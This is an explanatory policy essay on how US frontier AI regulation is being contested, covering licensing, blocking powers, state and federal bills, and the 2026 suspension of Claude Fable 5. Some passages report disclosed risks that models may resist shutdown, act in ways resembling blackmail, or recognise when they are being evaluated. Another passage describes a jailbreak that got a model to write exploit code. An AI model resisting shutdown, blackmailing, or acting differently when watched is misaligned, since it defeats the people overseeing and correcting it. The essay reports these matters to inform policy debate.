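# Why AI companies that accept catastrophic risk disagree about how to regulate it

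## The risk the firms accept and the rules on offer

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. Several of these companies say the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control over AI. Since 2023, legislators in several US states and in Congress have drafted laws to address that risk. The companies have opposed some drafts, asked for changes to others and backed a few, and they have often disagreed about the same draft.

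### What the companies have said about the risk

In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called regulation "essential" and asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). His description of the danger was mild by comparison. He wrote of capabilities that could be "significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security", but did not mention mass death or extinction, and he judged that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". By 2026 he was more open to slowing development. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged a slower pace in an essay published on 12 September 2026, Altman agreed, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI, according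 to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Anthropic had been more explicit in a letter of 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, a California legislator whose committee was considering an AI safety bill. Anthropic (2024) named two dangers: large-scale misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and AI systems that act destructively on their own. It thought that most existing models could not yet do such harm, but that models very probably would be able to in the near future. It also did not believe the private sector had "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively". In saying so, Anthropic accepted the ordinary economic case for regulation, which is that a developer collects the revenue from a powerful model while other people bear most of the damage if something goes wrong.

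In the same letter, Anthropic pointed out that most leading developers already had a safety framework, a written plan for testing and containing dangerous capabilities. It listed its own, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, and noted that 16 companies had promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A company would have little reason to write such a plan unless it thought the dangers were possible, although publishing one is also good publicity.

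Anthropic used its bluntest wording in its prospectus, the disclosure that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, which it published on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that the concern exists "within our organization". Reuters had seen a draft a month earlier. Its report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, lists behaviours that Anthropic thought its models could show, including attempts to "resist shutdown" and conduct "resembling blackmail". About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages covered risks of all kinds, compared with 48 on the business itself. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used about 38 pages for its own risks.

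A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what a company believes, because shareholders may sue over omitted risks and so the lawyers include everything. Anthropic's lists government regulation among the same hazards, as Bloomberg's reporters noted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic also kept some distance from the warning. It attributed the fear of existential harm to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. It said the danger arises if people misuse, replicate or weaponise AI or let it run with a high degree of autonomy, in the paraphrase of Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer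 thezvi complained after a close reading that existential risk appears briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that Anthropic plays the danger down. The 2024 letter is better evidence of what the company accepts, because there Anthropic spoke in its own name and drew a conclusion that could cost it money.

### The American laws and bills

Five US texts come up again and again in the dispute.

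- SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have obliged developers of the costliest models to follow safety protocols and would have let the state sue before any harm occurred; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, relies mainly on published safety frameworks and incident reports.
- New York's RAISE Act places similar duties of planning and reporting on large developers.
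- Illinois SB 315 appears beside SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as a closely related state law on frontier safety, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal bill that she co-sponsors.
- That federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, combines published frameworks with outside verifiers and emergency powers for the commerce secretary.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. They wanted a single national standard to replace a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Its terms are still changing. On 19 November Trahan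 released an outline under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, but nobody had published the full text by 29 November, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what shape their AI legislation would take.

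### The five parts of a rule

Any safety rule of this kind has to specify who is covered, what they must do, who checks compliance, when the state may act and what the penalty is. The July version of the FRONTIER Act specifies all five, and Trahan's office lists them in its summary.

The lowest tier covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An operation (or FLOP) is one arithmetic calculation, and the total measures the computing used to train a model. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has gross revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer has gross revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

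A developer's duties grow with its size. Every covered developer must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large ones must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to assess continuously whether their precautions are adequate. The verifier may see unredacted records at any time.

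Private auditors and verifiers do most of the checking, and a new under secretary of commerce licenses and oversees the verifiers. The government can seek penalties for a breach of duty before any damage occurs. It can also suspend or restrict a model, but only after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Ordinary fines are up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that defies an emergency order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance is a crime.

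In 2024 Anthropic broadly accepted SB 1047's coverage, which started at models costing more than $100 million to train, and it accepted a duty to write and publish a safety plan. It objected to a new state agency that would help set the standard for those plans, and to lawsuits over the plans' quality before anyone had suffered harm.

### Before or after harm, conduct or outcome

Regulatory instruments (legal tools) also differ in whether they let the state act before any harm occurs or only afterward. Some require specific conduct, such as running a test or filing a document, while others require an outcome and let the company choose the method.

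An autumn 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would regulate developers' conduct before any harm occurs. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would also regulate conduct in advance by requiring developers to maintain a way of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's summary.

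The FRONTIER Act's verifiers also act before harm occurs, but they judge results. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification and so has a stake in the bill, praised the sponsors for setting one public standard without writing a single testing method into law. Trahan's office defines adequate mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could lawfully carry more risk than a less useful one.

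| Instrument | When the state or a court acts | What the rule prescribes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval licensing | Before harm | Either, depending on the licence terms | Altman's 2023 suggestion of licences for models above a capability threshold |
| Blocking power | Before harm | Outcome | The commerce secretary suspends a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Prescribed tests | Before harm | Conduct | Developers hand models to the Department of Energy for testing |
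| Mandated safeguard | Before harm | Conduct | Developers maintain a means of shutdown |
| Independent verification | Before harm | Outcome | A licensed verifier judges whether precautions are adequate |
| Disclosure | Before harm | Conduct | Developers publish a safety framework |
| Incident reporting | After an incident, with or without harm | Conduct | A developer reports a loss of control over a model |
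| Reasonable-care liability | After harm | Conduct, by a general standard | A developer pays if a defect in its safety plan contributed to a catastrophe |
| Strict liability | After harm | Outcome | A developer pays for the catastrophe however careful it was |

The table omits compute thresholds because they determine only who is covered, and any of these instruments can use one. The timing column can be misleading about liability, since a liability rule can change behaviour long before a court hears a case. A company that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to prevent it. Anthropic called this deterrence and based its 2024 counterproposal on it.

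Legislators can combine several instruments in one bill. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted both a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Why accepting the risk does not settle the choice

Medicines and cars both kill people, but American law regulates them differently. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it based on clinical trials. A carmaker certifies for itself that a new model meets federal safety standards, then sells it and answers for defects through recalls and lawsuits. People can defend the rules for cars while accepting that cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. Their defence depends on whether a test before sale can find the danger, whether recalls and compensation can repair much of the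 damage, and how much the public loses while it waits for approval.

People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about how to regulate it. An October 2026 opinion article on Common Dreams accepted Anthropic's warnings and argued for licensing. The writer reasoned that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm later, and nobody can pay for an existential harm. He added that licensing had made the drug, aviation and nuclear industries safer. In 2024, Anthropic started from the same danger and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It said that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that applying its own safety framework to its first product had exposed many ambiguities. It argued that a state agency that fixed standards too early could get them wrong and lock the industry into poor practice.

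Licensing needs an examiner who can tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and deterrence needs a company that can pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic's own prospectus casts doubt on both. The company told investors that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also said that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

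The size of the harm also affects which laws people want. SB 1047 counted damage above $500 million as a catastrophe. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to figures thezvi quoted. Although it also has computing contracts worth several times that sum, it could pay for a $500 million disaster, and the threat of paying might well make it careful. That threat does nothing about a disaster that leaves no one to sue. Two people can therefore accept the same list of risks and want different laws, because one is thinking of a large industrial accident and the other of human extinction.

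### Three kinds of objection

A design critique is an objection to how a rule works, made by someone who would accept another binding rule with the same aim. Anthropic's 2024 letter, headed "Support if amended", is a clear example. In it, the company listed the changes it wanted, including a deadline of 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents, and committed to supporting the bill if legislators made all of them. If they made only some, Anthropic said it might or might not support the bill. This was an unusually exact reversal condition, which is a stated circumstance in which an objector would drop its objection.

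The definition is vague, though, about what counts as "the same aim". Anthropic would have let each company decide what went into its safety plan. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, the state could only have punished companies that failed to publish or carry out a plan or lied about it. People who think the aim is to prevent disasters can call that a better design, but those who think the aim includes an outside check on precautions before a disaster will say that Anthropic removed the central part.

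Blanket opposition is resistance to any binding rule, whatever its design. Statements that sound like it are easy to find, but a real case is harder to establish. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans, and called the bill "unfixable". An objector who calls a bill unfixable offers no amendment that anyone could test. But the letter came from a government and concerned one bill, and in March the same administration asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so it may have objected partly because a state was making the rule.

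That complaint is a forum objection, a claim that a different level of government should make the rule. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made it at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers wanted "a harmonized national approach" and said that preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) was not an end in itself. Conflicting state rules raise costs, and Schruers argued that small businesses bear the heaviest burden. But the objection leaves open how strict the national rule should be, so companies that want one strong law can make the same argument as companies that hope for none.

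Forum objections can also cover only some issues. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Anthropic's 2024 design critique included a small forum objection, arguing that the debate over military uses of AI belonged at the federal level. Trahan's November outline is harder for the trade group to answer, because companies would get a national rule and still have to obey any stricter state law.

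## Licensing and government approval before release

Under pre-approval licensing, a developer or a model may not proceed until a public authority approves. Altman suggested a version of this to Congress in 2023. People have since used "licensing" for four different arrangements, and an objection that works against one often does not apply to the others.

- A government can license the developer. Officials examine the company, including its security and its safety procedures, and a company that passes may release models without asking again each time. Banks operate on this principle.
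- It can approve each model, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new medicine. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, expects Democrats in Congress to push for this. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), he predicts a federal AI department that must review and approve every frontier model.
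- It can license large data centres, so that nobody may train a very powerful model at a site without a permit.
- It can ask developers to submit models for testing before release, while leaving them free to release a model whatever the testers find. This is not a licence in law, though critics call it one when they suspect that a company could not safely refuse.

Licensing developers can stop a careless company before it builds anything, but it does little when a careful company's model turns out to have an unexpected dangerous ability. Requiring approval for each model can detect that ability, but only after training, when the model already exists on the company's computers. Data-centre licences apply during training, and large data centres are hard to hide, but a company can still train an unsafe model in a well-run data centre.

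### The case for asking permission first

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for governing AI proposed that a new regulator license data centres for training models and then license the models for deployment, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and licensing would include outside testing. The two licences complement each other because the first is required before a dangerous model exists and the second once someone can test it. Microsoft runs very large data centres, so the rules would apply to its own business, but it could also afford to comply more easily than most rivals.

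Markus Anderljung and many co-authors made the academic case the same year in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that capabilities spread as other people build or copy similar systems. They concluded that the government needs safety standards, a way to see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcing the standards. They considered licensing as one such means, alongside a supervisor with enforcement powers, so the paper supports licensing less firmly than people sometimes suppose.

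Licensing differs from other kinds of enforcement mainly because the developer must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, whereas otherwise the state must show that a model is dangerous before it can act. Under licensing, a model stays off the market while doubt remains. This matters most when a release is irreversible. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. If people can only reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off within hours. The case for approval before release is therefore stronger for published weights than for models like ChatGPT and Claude, though even a few hours may be enough for an attacker.

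### The executive order of June 2026

Trump chose voluntary testing in an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

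The 30 days run before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the review could end long before the public sees the model. Press reports usually described it only as a review before public release. The benchmark is also narrow, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Under section 3(c) of the order, section 3 cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That limit applies only to section 3, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws. The order therefore does not guarantee that companies will never face a compulsory licence.

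An earlier draft of the order set a 90-day review period, while technology companies wanted 14 days, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). Trump had planned to sign that draft on 21 May. He cancelled after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who argued that even a voluntary 90-day review would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relied on reporting by Semafor. OpenAI had backed the 90-day version. Tech Times also repeats a claim that Sacks secured the clause against licensing. If he did, he secured it before those calls, since Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the same clause in the May draft.

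Altman said the final order "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also praised it. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, welcomed it but said the government also needed the power to block a dangerous model. Nobody in the industry seems to have expected the government to block one within two weeks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models that share one underlying system, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's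 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every company's frontier models. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

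At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

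Lutnick relied on export-control law. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out his two grounds in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A separate regulation lets the department demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

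The firm's lawyers considered both uses novel. Commerce had previously tried to control models' weights, but never a model itself. It had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that he had exceeded his authority.

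On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. He also kept the option of reimposing the controls. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports his announcement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Four weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory approval system.

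People still dispute whether the danger was real. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, had examined its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it said blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that nearly everything in public was second-hand and often came from people with a stake in it. He also cited a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a concern Anthropic said nobody had raised with it.

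The lack of a set procedure did harm regardless of which side was right about the danger. Lutnick had no published standard to apply, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what would get a model pulled. His letter gave no details, so the company could not easily tell what would bring the model back. Export controls were also a "blunt tool" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), because a rule about foreigners took the model away from Americans too. Anthropic regained its market by making promises about future models to the official who had closed it.

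In the government's defence, Lutnick acted within a day of the warning. A process with notice, evidence and a hearing might have taken weeks, which would have been too long if the flaw had been as bad as officials feared. So a law that sets a procedure for blocking models probably also needs to let the government act immediately in an emergency and require it to produce its evidence soon afterwards.

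OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users the government had approved, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. OpenAI agreed, though Altman wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme had in practice become a compulsory licence, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get one. According to Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026), some executives told Politico that this was worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

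### Whether officials know enough to approve a model

Ball's complaint is the core of the first objection to approval. Officials can approve models sensibly only if they have a standard for telling safe models from dangerous ones and people able to apply it, and the government has neither. An official will therefore refuse everything, because nobody will blame him for a model that never came out. Ball, who had seen the government from the inside, said he knew of nobody in the administration with experience of frontier AI. He also pointed out that senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that the rest of its staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis.

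Governments can fix much of this by hiring, and they can also borrow expertise from the companies. Anthropic promised in June to assign technical staff to work beside government testers, and Zuckerberg has made a similar offer on behalf of Meta. Licensing also helps because the applicant has to produce the evidence, just as drug companies run their own clinical trials and the FDA reviews the results.

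But that reply works only if somebody knows which evidence to ask for, and Ball doubts that anyone does. He argues that developers learn what good safeguards look like by watching large numbers of people use a model, so much of the evidence does not exist before release. The Fable episode partly supports him. Government and private testers had worked on the model for weeks, yet Amazon found a new weakness almost at once. If the United States had required approval, officials might well have approved Fable, and the same argument would have followed. Releasing a model in stages, starting with small groups, would supply some of the missing evidence, but a small group will find fewer flaws than a large one.

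### Delay and the race with China

Sacks made the best-known version of the objection about delay in August 2026, when he attacked a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. He said both Amodei and Hassabis supported the proposal. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences, and predicted that models would be "lined up in a queue waiting to get their test done". Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that sides with him, reports the remark. Sacks said the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration take years to approve new products, and concluded that China would win.

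He had said in June, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, that America was only six to nine months ahead of China. If he is right, a 90-day review would use up between a third and a half of the lead, and a review that took years would outlast it. Ball makes a similar argument about revenue. He says developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of waiting costs them a large share of the revenue.

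Drug approval is weaker evidence than it seems that licensing would delay AI releases, because companies' own trials take up most of the years before a drug reaches patients. A legislature can also set a deadline for the regulator to act. Under American law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans, unless the FDA orders it to stop. A similar rule for AI would prevent a queue, because a company could release its model if the regulator had not objected in time. It would also make the licence closer to a power to block releases, since officials would have to give grounds for stopping one.

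Sacks's argument also treats a delay in release as a delay in progress. While officials review a finished model, its developer can keep using it and start training the next one, so the country's technical lead need not shrink by the length of the review. The review does shorten the time in which customers and defenders have the model. Not all developers act as if every month were decisive. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company can plan around a six-week delay it chooses more easily than a wait of unknown length. Delay is a good argument against open-ended review but a much weaker one against a short review with a firm deadline.

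### Political favour

An official who can refuse permission can also attach conditions unrelated to safety. Companies that need permission to earn money will be tempted to accept them, and the official will learn that they do. Sacks expects Democrats to use this leverage to censor what models say about politics. Other critics worry about the present administration. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the June order could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the government, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the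 order also lacks criteria for choosing trusted partners.

All of this happened without a licensing law. Lutnick's leverage over Anthropic came from export controls, when the president had formally ruled out mandatory approval under the order. Favouritism is therefore a danger even without licensing, and a statute might reduce it by making officials publish their criteria, record their reasons and defend them in court. Senators negotiating a bill in the autumn wanted companies to be able to challenge a blocked release in federal court. That would help, but less than it seems, because a lawsuit rarely ends within 18 days and judges tend to defer to the government on national security, so a company may well decide that it is easier to please the official.

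Sacks has been inconsistent about giving the government a say over releases. He repeatedly warned against it, but the day after Lutnick's letter he sided with the administration and said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

### The cost to new entrants

Sacks also accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means using regulation to shut out competitors. Preparing an application costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, but the large one has far more revenue to cover it. An approval system would therefore protect the companies that already lead, which might explain why some of them favour it.

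The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, and Anthropic points to such exemptions in the bills it has supported. Paperwork is a minor expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Delay is a heavier burden, because a start-up with one product has nothing to sell while it waits for approval, whereas an established company can keep selling its previous model. Informal systems may be worse for newcomers than formal ones, since Jassy could phone the treasury secretary about a flaw in another company's model and most founders could not. Ball also worries that if only organisations the government trusts can use the best models, the most powerful groups in the country will gain the most from them.

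### Models that never leave the company

The last objection is that approval before release is too weak, because some of the gravest dangers can arise earlier. Thieves could steal a model's weights, the model could escape human control during training, or the developer could use it to build a more capable successor. A long review might even make these dangers worse, since it gives the company good reason to use its best model internally in the meantime, while the public and most officials know only the older ones.

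This objection is sound, but it supports moving the checkpoint rather than abolishing it. Microsoft's data-centre licence would apply before training. Amodei, in his essay of 30 November, asked for risk assessments when a developer starts to train a new frontier model, when it first uses one internally, and at release. He is particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves and build their successors without human involvement. Anthropic is now testing its own rule of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making the next one more capable.

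Officials who supervised training and internal use would see a company's most valuable secrets and have to judge unfinished research, so the doubts about expertise and favouritism apply more strongly to these earlier checks.

### Testing without the power to refuse

Altman went to Washington in June 2026, days after Trump signed the order, with a proposal meant to avoid most of these problems. Under it, the government could examine every model but could not block a release. He asked members of Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department, and for more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also urged them to reject any requirement for federal approval before release, according to people familiar with his message cited in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*.

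Testing is useful even when the testers cannot block a release. A developer that learns of a flaw will often fix it to keep its product from causing a disaster. Officials who know what a new model can do have time to warn banks, hospitals and power companies and help them repair their software, which was much of the purpose of the June order. Companies may also be more candid with testers who cannot punish them. For much the same reason, American pilots report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA rather than by the aviation regulator.

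Altman's proposal is least helpful when the testers and the developer disagree. If the testers think a model could help someone attack the power grid and the company thinks they are exaggerating, the company can still release it. If the testers' warning were public, it might restrain the company, because customers, investors and courts could hold the company responsible for ignoring it. But the benchmarking process under the June order is classified, and officials who receive early access must respect confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so outsiders might never learn of the warning.

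The government is also likely to act on a bad result. In June the warning came from Amazon rather than official testers, and Lutnick imposed export controls although no law specified how the government should respond. More money for testing would produce more such warnings, so Congress would have to decide how officials may respond to them. OpenAI's later policy agenda would make CAISI the government's central testing body but does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release, according to Pielemeier and colleagues.

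## Power to block a model without a licence

Under a blocking power, companies may release models by default, but a public authority can stop or reverse a release on grounds stated in law. This would give officials a lawful way to stop a model that alarms them, which Altman's proposal lacks.

A licensing system keeps a model inside the company until officials approve it, whereas a blocking power lets the company release it unless they act. This difference matters most when officials are slow, short of staff or undecided. A blocking power also moves the burden of proof from the developer to the officials, so any remaining doubt favours release. Officials can stop a launch or withdraw a model months later when someone finds a flaw, although a withdrawal achieves little once the developer has published the weights.

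A power to block models avoids the queue that Sacks predicted, and officials cannot refuse a model by doing nothing. But the power is useless if they learn of a danger too late, so most of the proposals also have someone, usually a private evaluator, examine models. The proposals differ on who decides whether to block a model, on what grounds, how fast, and what appeal is allowed.

### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

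Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks. Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. With each major release, they would publish a system card, which reports on one model's abilities and tests. They would also publish a risk report covering all their models at least every six months.

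Each developer would have to engage an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or reviews a developer's claims about risk. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, work with the developer's most capable models, and publish a review saying whether it agreed with the company's estimate of the danger. A government agency would read all of these documents and could act in any of four cases:

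- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently disinterested or qualified.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The company's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that the models as deployed pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards working.

Only the last case requires evidence that a model is dangerous. In the others, the agency can act because the evidence is missing or unreliable, so a developer gains nothing by withholding information from its evaluator. The framework resembles a licence in that the developer has to produce a credible evaluation or risk a block.

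The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic suggested three safeguards against abuse of these powers:

- Court enforcement: the agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, it could perhaps act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.
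- Limited discretion: the agency could act only on the listed violations and never on its own judgement of the risk.
- Equal treatment with judicial review: the agency would hold models of equal capability to the same standards, and a developer could challenge a remedy through a fast court procedure.

The equal-treatment rule addresses the fear that officials will favour friendly companies, and the fast procedure addresses the slowness of ordinary lawsuits. But because the agency's discretion is limited, it could not act if government scientists found a danger that the company and its evaluator had both missed. Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to do the evaluator's work itself, which would solve this problem, but it does not expect that soon.

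Anthropic offered the safeguards as options that legislators could combine, and said legislators might begin with a lighter version. The framework therefore leaves open whether the agency can block a model by its own order or must first persuade a judge.

### The draft bill of October 2026

Anthropic wants a judge to decide whether a model can be blocked. Politico reported on 16 October that the company had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

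Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess each company periodically. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that the department could not suspend the model itself, even if its officials judged the risk imminent. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

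That last restriction looks like a response to Lutnick's use of export controls in June. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing a repeat. It also has a fair argument for the restriction, since a judge would have made Lutnick produce his evidence, and a single court would gain experience with these cases.

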